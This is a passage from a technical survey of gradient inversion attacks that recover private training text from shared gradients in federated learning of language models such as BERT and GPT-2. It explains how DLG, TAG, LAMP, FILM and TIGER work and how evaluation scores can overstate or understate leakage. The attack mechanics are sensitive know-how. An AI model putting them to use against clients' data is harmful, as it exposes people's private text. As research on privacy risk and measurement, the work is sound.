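A recovered sentence can match the general content of the original but get the details wrong. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence about a man "killed in a mysterious plane crash" on 29 March 1959 on his way to Bangui. Their attack, FILM, finds the words of a batch in the gradient and arranges them with the help of a language model. It returned a sentence about someone called Fox who "was killed in a plane crash while en route to Guadalcanal". The event is right, but the person, date and destination are wrong. The ROUGE-L score is about 0.42 and the named entity recovery ratio is zero. Whether such an output does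 any harm depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows whose message it is learns about a death, but one who doesn't may believe a false story.

ROUGE also handles paraphrases badly. If the original is "Anna is pregnant", the output "Anna is expecting a baby" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.5, while "Anna is not pregnant" gets 0.86, even though only the first reveals the pregnancy. ROUGE-L and BLEU, a related score from machine translation, both count matching tokens, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as measures of semantic similarity.

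Images also have parts where small errors matter. The number plate of a car in the background may cover only a few dozen pixels, so a reconstruction can have a good PSNR for the whole picture and still leave the plate unreadable. Deng and colleagues' argument is therefore mainly about how much of the private information depends on a small part of the input, which happens more often with text than with images.

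### How reporting choices move the scores

Some differences between published scores come from the scoring rather than the attacks. *DAGER*, a 2024 attack that recovers whole batches exactly, has a ROUGE-1 of 100.0 but a ROUGE-2 of only 86.0 on single sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, with GPT-2. Some SST-2 entries are a single word, so they contain no word pairs, and the scoring library gives them a ROUGE-2 of 0 even when the attack has recovered the word. The researchers kept this behaviour to avoid rerunning older attacks they had scored the same way. Their ROUGE-2 rises to 94.6 for batches of 16, so judging by ROUGE-2 alone would make larger batches seem easier to attack.

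Counting the markers that a program adds to each sentence can raise a score. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) leaves the start, end and padding markers out of its ROUGE scores because they have no meaning. If the start and end markers counted, an attack that found none of the words in a five-word sentence would still get 2 of 7 tokens right.

When a decoder learns to predict the next token, the final token of a sentence serves only as a target, so DAGER cannot recover it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) leaves this token out of its scores for decoders, and DAGER reaches a ROUGE-1 between 86 and 94 in that paper's tests without noise. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* requires the token for exact recovery, and DAGER recovers no sentence exactly there, partly because of the missing token.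 A 16-token sentence recovered without its last token has a ROUGE-1 of 97 but an exact recovery of zero.

The gradient does not determine the order of the sentences or images in a batch, so evaluators also have to decide which output belongs to which original. Kalikman and colleagues pair each output with a different original and choose the pairing with the highest total ROUGE-1, while *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* does the same with ROUGE-L. Suppose a batch contains "the cat chased the mouse" and "the dog chased the ball", and an attack returns the first sentence twice. Comparing each output with its closest original would give an average ROUGE-1 of 1.0. One-to-one pairing gives 0.8, which is still high for an attack that missed one sentence completely.

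Unrelated English texts share common words, so a ROUGE-1 above zero may mean very little. "The price of the house" scores 0.4 against the sentence about the cat because both contain "the" twice. Shared words probably also explain why the older attack LAMP scored higher on longer texts when Kalikman and colleagues ran it on single texts with an encoder. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 9.8 for texts of 16 tokens to 26.8 for texts of 256, although longer texts should be harder to recover.

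ROUGE-L has more than one definition. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, divide the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer text. If an attack recovers only the first five tokens of a ten-token sentence, their formula gives 0.5, while the F1 version, which weights precision and recall equally, gives 0.67.

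Papers also differ in whether they show typical results or the best ones. For each batch size, Gupta and colleagues print the best sentence from 20 batches and give the averages in a separate chart. An attack that produced an impressive sentence in only one batch out of ten would still have an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 batches. Printing the best sentence fits their stated aim of recovering at least one sentence from a batch, but the printed examples do not show what usually happens. Their best outputs for batches of 16 and 128 Enron sentences both name Andrew Fastow, the company's finance chief, but one mentions $35 million and the other more than $1 billion.

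Deng and colleagues report that TAG recovers "up to 88.9%" of the tokens, which is eight of the nine tokens in one short sentence. Their averages for four models of different sizes range from 29% to 50%, with ROUGE-2 between 3% and 15%. They also report a cosine similarity of up to 0.93 between recovered and original token embeddings, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They computed it after reducing the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In the example they plot, this reduces the vectors from 312 dimensions to two. Vectors that almost coincide in the plot can lie far apart in the other 310 dimensions, and the attack needs all 312 to find the right token.

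### Scores and privacy harm

Recent work tries to measure the recovery of sensitive content directly. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports an F1 score for entities alongside ROUGE, because word overlap may not show whether an attack recovered names and clinical concepts. F1 combines the share of original entities that the attack found with the share of its output entities that appear in the original, so it falls when an attack invents names, unlike the named entity recovery ratio. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025), which generates artificial text from private records, similarly measures privacy separately from word overlap. It counts the share of texts that contain any private information and the share of private entities that appear in the output, and uses ROUGE only to check for copying.

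Counting entities is also an imperfect measure, since a sentence can be very private without containing any names, and a correct name can appear with a wrong fact. Suppose a batch contains "Anna has diabetes" and "Ben has asthma", and the attack returns "Anna has asthma" and "Ben has diabetes". Both names are correct, so a ratio that covers only names is a perfect 1, and ROUGE-1 is 0.67. Both returned statements are false, although the attacker has correctly learned that one of the two people has diabetes and the other has asthma.

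In some settings the attacker wants one particular fact, and researchers can score whether the attacker recovers it. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that learn to navigate and reports how often the attacker correctly infers the agent's action, along with the image measures.

The reported recovery rate for medical text depends heavily on the unit counted. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious server that adds a small module to the shared model to capture text. They recovered 31% to 44% of "sentences" exactly, but each "sentence" is a window of 32 tokens, and a report usually fills between 5 and 40 windows. If the attacker had an independent 42% chance of recovering each window, they would recover a complete five-window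 report about 1% of the time, though a single window may be enough to reveal a diagnosis. The hospitals' texts had been stripped of identifying details before the researchers received them, so the experiment could not measure how often an attack recovers a patient's name.

Computing any of these scores requires the original, which a real attacker does not have. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* notes that the attacker can judge an output only by how closely its gradient fits the observed one. An attack that produces a few true sentences among many false ones is therefore less dangerous than its best score suggests. Gupta and colleagues ran FILM 100 times on batches of 16 sentences and counted a sentence as strongly leaked if its ROUGE-L was above 0.25. By that standard they recovered 34% of the sentences, but only 7% of the outputs were good, and an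 attacker would have had to identify those without the originals.

Precision, the share of outputs that are real, measures how far an attacker can trust what the attack returns. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes an attack that checks each candidate sentence against the gradient before accepting it. In a reduced version of the attack for GPT-2, the check accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact. For Pythia-160M, the smallest of the models that the full attack targets, it accepted 100 sentences from a batch of 128 film reviews, and all of them were exact.

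The choice of measure also affects how much protection a defence seems to give. Faustini and colleagues studied how much privacy a given amount of gradient noise provides in practice. For text, they found reconstruction attacks a more useful test than membership inference, in which the attacker only guesses whether an example was in the training data. One of their four text measures, METEOR, accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, so it would score the paraphrase about Anna higher than ROUGE does.

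Average scores can mislead about how well noise protects images, as they can about a batch of images. Zhang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the gradients of many handwritten digits and attacked each one. The average error suggested reasonable protection, but some digits were much easier to recover than others.

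## Matching gradients when the input is text

Gradient matching needs an input that can change by small amounts, so Zhu and colleagues searched over embeddings instead of token IDs. For "The weather is nice.", the attacker skips the vocabulary lookup and feeds seven vectors of 768 random numbers directly into BERT. The attacker then compares the dummy gradient with the client's, adjusts all 5,376 numbers to reduce the difference, and finally replaces each vector with the closest row of the embedding matrix.

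Unlike in the image attacks, the attacker can compute the second derivatives without altering the network, because BERT uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

### DLG on BERT

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on three sentences from the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They used a randomly initialized BERT model, with masked-word prediction as the task. For one sentence, a 21-token invitation to propose tutorials, the random starting vectors were closest to the rows for tokens such as "toni", "asbestos" and "nail". After 10 iterations, 18 of the 21 tokens had not changed, and none was right. After 20, only two words were wrong, with "denver softly" in place of "learning topics". After 30, all three sentences were readable throughout.

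The sudden change between iterations 10 and 20 comes from the lookup. A vector can move a long way while the same row remains the closest, and then the token changes all at once. A half-recovered sentence can therefore look like pure noise, whereas a photograph at the same stage already shows an outline.

Three sentences are a small sample, and later researchers got much weaker results from DLG. Gupta and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 with single sentences from Wikipedia and measured an average ROUGE-1 of 0.03. Even the best output was a string of fragments, with "mathemat" three times in a row, and the same fragment appeared in the outputs for other sentences. The lookup returns the closest row of the embedding matrix, however far away it is, so even a failed search produces tokens.

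Gupta and colleagues also started DLG from slightly altered versions of a sentence about the construction of Fort Oswego. DLG corrected a single wrong word but returned gibberish when several tokens were wrong. They concluded that DLG succeeds only when the starting sentence differs from the original by one or two words, which an attacker who has never seen the original cannot arrange.

The results on BERT were better, though still far from those in the original paper. Balunović and colleagues attacked 100 sentences from CoLA, a collection of short example sentences from linguistics books that the model classifies as grammatical or not. DLG scored 59.3 on ROUGE-1 but only 7.7 on ROUGE-2, so it recovered many of the words but few of the pairs of adjacent words. These tests used pretrained parameters and a different training task from Zhu and colleagues' tests, among other differences, so they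 do not isolate the cause of the drop.

More computing time does not solve the problem. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* reports running three older attacks, including DLG, for 10,000 iterations instead of their usual 2,000 to 2,500. All three got stuck in a local optimum after about the usual number of iterations. At a local optimum, every small change makes the match worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

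### What goes wrong between tokens

The matching objective scores every point in a 768-dimensional space, but only 30,522 of those points are tokens. The search can therefore reach an excellent match with vectors that correspond to no token. Replacing them with the closest token embeddings changes the input, so the gradient of the final sentence differs from the one the search matched. In the basic method, the attacker does not check how much this worsens the match. For a photograph, the final step of rounding to valid pixel values changes almost nothing.

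Balunović and colleagues also noticed that the made-up vectors often grow steadily longer during the search, which can make a lookup by distance return the wrong token. They attribute the growth to attention, which compares vectors through dot products, so the search mostly adjusts each vector's direction and neglects its length. For example, suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, "nice" is (1, 0), "terrible" is (3, 2), and the search for "nice" ends at (3, 0.5). That vector points almost the same way as "nice" but is about three times as long. Its distance to "nice" is 2.06 and its distance to "terrible" is 1.5, so a lookup by distance returns "terrible". A lookup by angle returns "nice", because the cosine is 0.99 for "nice" and 0.91 for "terrible". Balunović and colleagues look tokens up by angle, and so do Kalikman and colleagues in their 2026 attack, TIGER.

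A near miss produces a different word, and how different depends on the model. In the untrained BERT that Zhu and colleagues attacked, the rows of the embedding matrix were random, so a word's neighbours were unrelated to it, as in "denver softly". Training tends to place related words near each other. Balunović and colleagues show intermediate steps of a TAG attack on a pretrained BERT, where the private sentence was "i have six too many marbles." After 1,000 steps the output had "seven" instead of "six" and "three" instead of "many". The attack later corrected the "six". If it had stopped at that point, the attacker would have read a plausible but false number, which is harder to spot than nonsense.

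### Why the words come back in the wrong order

Word order is lost because a weight gradient is a sum with one term for each token, and reordering the terms doesn't change the sum. Only BERT's position embeddings distinguish one order from another, and the search can cancel them out because the attacker can choose any vector.

Suppose the client's sentence is "weather is nice." and the search puts "weather" in the second place instead of the first. Write $e$ for a token's embedding and $p_1, p_2$ for the position embeddings of the first two places. The search can settle on the vector

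$$x'_2 = e_{\text{weather}} + p_1 - p_2$$

BERT then adds $p_2$, which gives $e_{\text{weather}} + p_1$, the same vector that the client's sentence produced. If the search shifts the other vectors in the same way, BERT receives the right set of vectors in the wrong order. Its layers treat all positions alike, and the classification marker has not moved, so every weight matrix in those layers gets the same gradient as it did from the client's sentence. All 24 orderings of the three words and the full stop therefore match the client's gradient perfectly.

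The lookup then discards the shift. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, token embeddings dominate position embeddings, so the shifted vector is usually still closest to "weather". The attacker gets the right words in whatever order the random start favoured.

Two things can still reveal the order of the tokens. If the client also trains the position embeddings, their gradient has a separate row for each position, and these rows change with the order. Zhu and colleagues matched the gradients of all trainable parameters, which may be why DLG put the tokens of their three sentences in the right places. Balunović and colleagues assumed that the client keeps both embedding tables fixed, so their attacker doesn't have these rows. The second clue appears after the lookup, because real rows of the embedding matrix lack the correction $p_1 - p_2$,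 and a sentence of real tokens in the wrong order no longer matches perfectly. The difference can be small, and Balunović and colleagues give "weather is nice." and "nice weather is." as sentences that might fit about equally well.

### TAG and its distance measure

TAG, the 2021 attack by Deng and colleagues, keeps the search of DLG and changes the measure of distance:

$$\mathcal{D}(\nabla W', \nabla W) = \|\nabla W' - \nabla W\|_2 + \alpha(\nabla W)\,\|\nabla W' - \nabla W\|_1$$

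Here $\nabla W'$ is the dummy gradient and $\nabla W$ is the client's. The first term is the straight-line distance between them, and the second is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The second term is included because most gradient entries in pretrained language models are close to zero while a few are large, so the large ones dominate the straight-line distance.

Suppose one entry is off by 1 and a hundred others are each off by 0.01. Correcting all hundred small errors lowers the straight-line distance only from about 1.005 to 1, but it halves the sum of absolute differences from 2 to 1. The small entries therefore influence the search almost entirely through the second term. The weight $\alpha$ is largest in the first layers and shrinks with depth, because the first layers are closest to the input.

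Deng and colleagues report that TAG recovers about 1.5 times as many tokens as DLG and reaches about 2.5 times its ROUGE-2. They illustrate this with two sentences about running a conference, and say that TAG recovers more than twice as many words. Counting shared words as ROUGE-1 does, TAG recovers 11 of 16 words in one sentence and DLG recovers 5, which fits the claim. In the other, TAG recovers 14 of 20 and DLG recovers 13, and only DLG recovers the last seven words in their correct order. Balunović and colleagues later tested TAG on CoLA, using their own version because no public code existed. TAG raised ROUGE-1 from 59.3 to 78.9 but ROUGE-2 only from 7.7 to 10.2, so the new distance mainly helps to find words rather than their order.

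Deng and colleagues then compared four models of increasing size on a mixture of sentences from CoLA, film reviews and news. The two smaller ones are TinyBERTs, compact models trained to imitate BERT.

| Model | Layers | Hidden dimension | Tokens recovered (%) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4 | 312 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 3.1 | 22.4 | 503 |
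| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 6 | 768 | 38.4 | 35.0 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 526 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 7.8 | 38.1 | 1,279 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 49.6 | 48.7 | 15.0 | 53.1 | 1,673 |

Larger models leaked more on every measure, and the researchers suggested that small models resist such attacks better. The BERT-large scores should be read with some caution because its ROUGE-L is higher than its ROUGE-1. This cannot happen if both scores use the balanced formula, because every token in a common subsequence is also a shared token, so Deng and colleagues must have computed the two scores differently.

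How much text TAG recovers also depends on the model's parameters. With the six-layer TinyBERT on CoLA, it recovered 48.8% of the tokens when the model was pretrained and 34.1% when it was randomly initialised. On a single test sentence, the recovered share ranged from 33% to 60% depending on the distribution of the random parameters.

### Counting possible sentences

Deng and colleagues also blamed the number of possible tokens at each position, which exceeds the 256 levels of a single brightness value. But a colour pixel combines three such values, which gives it about 16.8 million possibilities, roughly 550 times as many as a token position.

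The number of possible inputs cannot be what makes text hard to recover, because an attacker using gradient-based optimization does not try them one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has as many possible versions as a text of about 1,650 tokens, and BERT accepts at most 512. Yet DLG recovered images of that size almost perfectly from the gradients of untrained networks.

The number of candidates matters when the attacker has no slope to guide the search. Nine different words have 362,880 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *SOMP* (2026) lists an exponentially growing search space and interference between tokens among the reasons earlier text attacks scale badly. The search-space explanation fits the stage in which an attack shuffles tokens much better than the stage in which it adjusts vectors.

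Deng and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size in one experiment, attacking a six-layer TinyBERT on CoLA with a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens and with the usual 30,522. TAG recovered 54.6% of the tokens with the smaller vocabulary and 34.1% with the larger one, with ROUGE-2 scores of 11.8 and 6.4. They reported changing only the vocabulary and concluded that a smaller one leaks more.

But a vocabulary also determines how a program cuts sentences into tokens, and the smaller list was not made for English. Deng and colleagues cite *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) as its source, and that paper used the vocabulary of Google's Chinese BERT. In *CLUECorpus2020*, Xu, Zhang and Dong (2020) counted 14,642 Chinese tokens and only 3,529 English ones among that vocabulary's 21,128 entries. CoLA's sentences are in English, so many of their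 words must break into fragments. Cui and colleagues show "probability" as three pieces, although it is a single token in the English vocabulary. *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation* (2019) gives the example of "Confluence", which becomes "con", "fl", "ue" and "nce".

The two percentages therefore measure different things. With the Chinese list, an attack can get credit for recovering "con" without recovering "Confluence", and short fragments recur more often than whole words do. But each sentence also has more tokens to recover, which should make the attack harder. The experiment does not separate these effects from the effect of having fewer candidates. A cleaner test would keep the English tokenisation and delete rows that the test sentences never use.

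### LAMP: gradient matching with a language model

LAMP, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2022, combines gradient matching with a search over word orders. It also uses a prior for text, much as image attacks use total variation.

1. The attacker draws 500 random sets of vectors and keeps the one whose gradient fits best. They then try 500 random orders of that set and again keep the best.
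2. For 75 steps, they adjust the vectors to reduce the gradient mismatch plus a penalty on length.
3. They generate 200 rearranged versions of the current sequence one after another, and accept a version whenever it improves a combined score for gradient fit and natural language.
4. They return to step 2 with the best sequence and repeat the cycle, up to 2,000 adjustment steps in total. At the end, they look up the closest token for each vector by angle.

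The penalty in step 2 addresses the growing vectors. With $n$ made-up vectors $x_i$ and a vocabulary of $V$ rows $e_j$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i\|_2 - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\|e_j\|_2\right)^2$$

If the rows of the embedding matrix have an average length of 1.4 and the made-up vectors have grown to an average length of 3, the penalty is 2.56. It is zero when the two averages are equal. Because the penalty constrains only the average, one vector can still be too long if another is too short.

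In step 3, the attacker can swap two tokens, move one token elsewhere, move a run of neighbouring tokens, or move the beginning of the sequence to its end. These moves can get past barriers that stop small adjustments, but they only rearrange the existing tokens, so a missing word has to come from the adjustments in step 2.

To judge whether a sequence is natural English, the attacker uses GPT-2's next-token predictions. The language score is the average surprise per token:

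$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\log P(t_{l+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_l)$$

Balunović and colleagues used an existing version of GPT-2 trained with BERT's vocabulary, so both models split text into the same tokens. The attacker accepts a move if it lowers the total score, which is the gradient score plus a weight times the language score. Suppose the current sequence is "nice weather is.", with a gradient score of 0.30 and a language score of 6, and the weight is 0.2, as in LAMP with the cosine distance. The total is 1.50. Moving "nice" after "is" might raise the gradient score to 0.31 and lower the language score to 4, for a total of 1.11, so the attacker accepts the move even though the gradient fits a little worse.

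For the gradient score, LAMP uses either TAG's distance or the cosine distance that Geiping and colleagues introduced for images. The table gives results on 100 CoLA sentences with BERT-base, including versions of LAMP with one part removed, all of which use the cosine distance.

| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 59.3 | 7.7 | 46.2 |
| TAG | 78.9 | 10.2 | 53.3 |
| LAMP, cosine distance | 89.6 | 51.9 | 76.2 |
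| LAMP, TAG's distance | 87.5 | 47.5 | 73.2 |
| LAMP without the length penalty | 84.5 | 38.0 | 69.1 |
| LAMP without GPT-2 | 86.7 | 26.6 | 66.9 |
| LAMP without rearranging | 86.6 | 29.6 | 67.4 |
| LAMP, rearranging only at the end | 87.4 | 28.6 | 66.9 |

LAMP recovered five times as many word pairs as TAG but only modestly more single words. The test sentences typically have five to nine words, and both attacks weaken with longer sentences and larger batches.

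Removing GPT-2 from LAMP cut ROUGE-2 by almost half but hardly changed ROUGE-1, so the language model mainly helps put words in the right order. Rearranging without GPT-2 scored slightly worse than not rearranging on all three datasets. The differences were 0.3 to 3 points, while ROUGE-2 had a standard deviation of 2.4 across runs of the full attack with different random starts. This is weak evidence that rearranging without GPT-2 does harm, but good evidence that the gradient score, used in this way, gives little guidance on order. LAMP scores a rearranged sequence with its adjusted vectors, which may already contain corrections for their old positions, in which case moving a word to the right place can worsen the score.

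GRAB, the newer attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, supports this reading. After each round of adjustments, it looks up the tokens, then rearranges them and computes a new gradient for each candidate sequence. It goes through the sentence position by position, tries every recovered token in each one, and keeps the four sequences with the smallest gradient mismatch. GRAB recovered more text than LAMP on the same three collections without using an outside language model. The gradient contains information about token order, but the attacker has to compare sequences of real tokens to extract it.

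Rearranging explains only part of LAMP's lead over TAG. Without that step, LAMP still scored 29.6 on ROUGE-2, almost three times TAG's 10.2. Choosing a good starting point contributed little. Starting from a single random set of vectors lowered ROUGE-2 from 51.9 to 48.1 on CoLA but raised it from 56.9 to 60.8 on film reviews.

The cosine distance mattered most for models that had already learned the client's task. After two passes of training on CoLA, LAMP's ROUGE-1 score with TAG's distance fell from 87.5 to 40.3, close to TAG's own 40.2. With the cosine distance, it fell only to 85.8. Training shrinks the gradient, but the cosine distance compares only directions, so the gradient's size doesn't affect it.

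Even the better outputs contained errors. For the review line "i also believe that resident evil is not it", LAMP returned "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it", which drops the verb "is" and repeats part of the film title. TAG's version began with "resident" and had almost no two words in their original order.

### Whether small models leak less

The results of Balunović and colleagues contradict Deng and colleagues' advice on model size. The table shows ROUGE-1 on CoLA for three of the models.

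| Attack | TinyBERT, 6 layers | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 37.7 | 59.3 | 82.7 |
| TAG | 43.9 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| LAMP, cosine distance | 93.9 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| LAMP, TAG's distance | 94.5 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

The small model appears to be the safest of the three under DLG and TAG, as Deng and colleagues had found, but it leaks the most under LAMP. The private sentences were the same throughout, so the small model's low scores were due to the weakness of the older searches. The distance measure cannot explain them, because LAMP recovered almost everything from the small model using TAG's distance. On longer film reviews, LAMP with the cosine distance also scored higher on the small model (76.0) than on BERT-base (64.7).

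The figures for BERT-large are harder to compare with the others because Balunović and colleagues gave DLG and TAG 10,000 steps on that model and 2,500 on the smaller ones, and they used a different optimiser. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the longer search. They also did not test the four-layer TinyBERT, whose vectors have only 312 numbers. LAMP shows that having fewer layers does not protect a client, but it does not show whether shorter vectors do.

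### Later changes to the search

By 2026, matching the whole gradient had become impractical for large models. Kalikman and colleagues describe it as computationally intensive and unstable on modern language models. At each step, the attacker must run the entire model, compute its gradient and differentiate that gradient, and the number of vectors to optimize grows with every sentence in the batch.

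TIGER keeps the adjustable embeddings and the final lookup, but instead of comparing full gradients, it tests each token's vector against a condition imposed by the gradients of the attention layers. It needs only the first 15 layers of the model. The attacker scales each vector to length one before the test, because the search could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking every vector towards zero.

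The attacker also uses more prior knowledge than in DLG to choose where the search starts. They record which embeddings occur at each position in a large collection of Wikipedia passages, then draw starting vectors that resemble them. The search runs from 500 such starts for up to 3,000 steps each, and the attacker keeps the result that fits best.

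## Reading the words from the gradient and putting them in order

Gradient matching tries to reproduce the client's gradient as one long list of numbers. But if the client trains the embedding matrix, an attacker can read which tokens occur in the text directly from that matrix's gradient, and then only has to find their order.

### Why absent words leave empty rows

A token's embedding affects the model only where the token occurs. Raising one number in the row for "cat" changes the input at every place where "cat" stands and nowhere else, so the effect on the loss is the sum of the effects at those places:

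$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $E_v$ is the row of the embedding matrix for token $v$, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $e_i$ is the embedding the model reads there. If a token does not occur, the sum has no terms and that token's entire row of the gradient is zero.

Take the sentence "the cat chased the mouse" and a vocabulary of five words, the four in the sentence and "dog". Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the error signals at the five places are (0.2, −0.1), (0.5, 0.3), (−0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.2). The gradient of the embedding matrix is then:

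| Row | Places where the word occurs | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 and 4 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| cat | 2 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| chased | 3 | (−0.4, 0.1) |
| mouse | 5 | (−0.3, 0.2) |
| dog | none | (0, 0) |

The attacker sees the first and last columns and can rule out "dog". This vocabulary allows 3,125 five-word sequences. If the attacker knows that the sentence has five words and uses exactly the other four words, 240 sequences remain. If the attacker also knows that "the" occurs twice, 5!/2! = 60 remain. With BERT's full vocabulary, the same knowledge cuts the 2.6 × 10²² possible five-token sequences to 60.

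An image classifier has no lookup table, so none of its weights corresponds to a particular brightness level. The leak affects any data that enters a model through a lookup table.

### What an unordered list gives away

McMahan and colleagues had noticed that a model whose input is a plain list of words reveals those words. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that the same holds for models that read words in sequence, as long as they start with a trained embedding layer. In its attack, one participant in the training tested whether a particular text was in another participant's data by listing the words in each batch and checking whether any list contained every word of that text.

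This test never misses a text that is in the batch, but it also accepts texts whose words are spread over several others. On Yelp reviews of health services, its precision (the share of positive answers that were right) was 92% for batches of 32 reviews and 62% for batches of 512. On lists of places that Foursquare users had visited, precision fell from 99% for batches of 100 to 62% for batches of 2,000.

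Melis and colleagues also inferred almost perfectly which kind of doctor the reviews in a batch were about. Words such as "acne" and "mole" pointed to dermatologists, and "depression" and "sessions" to psychiatrists. Zhu and colleagues later called the embedding leak "shallow" because it reveals the words without their order, which leaves the original sentence ambiguous. That is fair if the attacker wants the sentence, but a list of words that includes "depression" and "psychiatrist" can expose a client on its own.

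### Counting the words

A nonzero row shows that a word occurs, but not how often. The row's length is an unreliable guide to the count in a short text, because the contributions from different places can partly cancel. In the table above, "the" occurs twice, yet its row is shorter than the row for "cat" (0.42 against 0.58).

Some models offer a better guide, a bias in the last layer with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. When the model predicts words, the entry for token $v$ has a gradient of

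$$\sum_i \big(p_i(v) - [y_i = v]\big)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to $v$ at prediction $i$, $y_i$ is the correct token, and the bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. An untrained model with 30,522 tokens gives each of them a probability of about 0.00003. If it has to predict all five words of the example, the entry is close to −2 for "the", −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Fowl and colleagues estimated word frequencies this way with more than 99% accuracy, and they did not need to tamper with the model for this step.

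Position embeddings leak in the same way. BERT and GPT-2 keep them in a table with one row per position, and the row for position 30 receives a gradient only if some sentence reaches that position. Gupta and colleagues used this to find the length of the longest sentence in a batch. Newer models such as Pythia have no such table because they encode positions inside the attention calculation.

### When input and output share a matrix

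Many language models use the embedding matrix a second time, at the output, where they compare the final vector at each place with every row to score the possible next tokens. GPT-2 and BERT both do this. In a model with two separate matrices, as *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) explains, each place in the text updates only the input row of the word that stands there. If the matrices are the same, each row collects a second term:

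$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} + \sum_i \big(p_i(v) - [y_i = v]\big)\, h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the model's final vector at place $i$. The probabilities are never exactly zero, so no row is empty any more. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 at every place, the row for "dog" is a tenth of the sum of the final vectors. The row for "mouse" is usually much larger, because "mouse" is the correct answer at one place. If the model gave it a probability of 0.3 there, that place alone contributes −0.7 times the final vector.

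The output term is often the stronger one. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares shared and separate input and output matrices in OLMo-1B, a language model, after 10,000 training steps. Row lengths in the shared matrix followed the pattern of the separate output matrix, while the separate input matrix had hardly changed from its starting values.

An attacker can still separate the tokens that appear in the text from the rest by the size of their gradient rows. Fowl and colleagues took the gradient of GPT-2 on 13,824 tokens, computed the log of each row's length, and kept the rows more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This was 93.1% accurate. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes a cruder method, also on GPT-2, that keeps the 4,096 largest rows. These include 875 of the 906 tokens in the clients'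 text, but only about one in five of the rows kept belongs to a real token.

When the matrices are separate, the list contains no false tokens but may miss some. In next-token training the last token is only a target, so "mouse" in the example would get an empty row and be left off the list. On Pythia-160M the same attack found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones. Most of the 55 it missed were probably last tokens that occur nowhere else.

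The problem does not arise when the client trains BERT to classify sentences. The loss then does not depend on the output scores for words, so the gradient rows of absent tokens stay at zero.

### FILM: a language model supplies the order

Two of the 60 orders in the example are ordinary English sentences, and a language model can find them quickly. LAMP had used GPT-2 to choose between rearranged candidates, but FILM, the 2022 attack by Gupta and colleagues, relied mainly on a language model to order the words.

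The attacker starts with the bag of words from the embedding gradient and builds a sentence from left to right by beam search, which keeps several unfinished sentences at once. The search begins with capitalized words. At each step it extends every unfinished sentence with words from the bag, uses the shared model to compute how probable each extension is, and keeps the 32 or so most probable. In the example, the search would soon hold both "The cat chased" and "The mouse chased", and would rank them by the probabilities the model has learned for sentences about cats and mice.

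The bag of words doesn't show how many times each word occurs, and language models tend to repeat words, so the attacker subtracts a penalty from a candidate sentence's score whenever a pair of adjacent words repeats. In the tests, this worked about as well as knowing the true counts.

The attacker then tries to improve the best sentence. For 200 steps it cuts the sentence into phrases and rearranges them, and for another 200 it swaps, deletes or inserts single tokens. It keeps whichever version has the lowest score:

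$$S(x) = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{n}\log P(x)\Big\} + \beta\, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}(x)\|$$

The first term is the perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the sentence well. The second is the length of the gradient that the candidate sentence would produce, which is small for sentences the model has already learned well. The formula never compares this gradient with the client's, although Gupta and colleagues describe the step as combining a language prior with gradient information. FILM uses the client's gradient only to recover the bag of words.

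The attack works best when the model has already memorised the client's text. With one sentence per batch, its average ROUGE-L on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 0.41 against pretrained GPT-2 and 0.53 after the model had trained on that collection. For one sentence about a stingray, the attack returned a jumble of "day" and "night" at the start of training and the exact sentence after 40,000 steps. By contrast, further training often makes gradient matching harder.

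### How much FILM recovers

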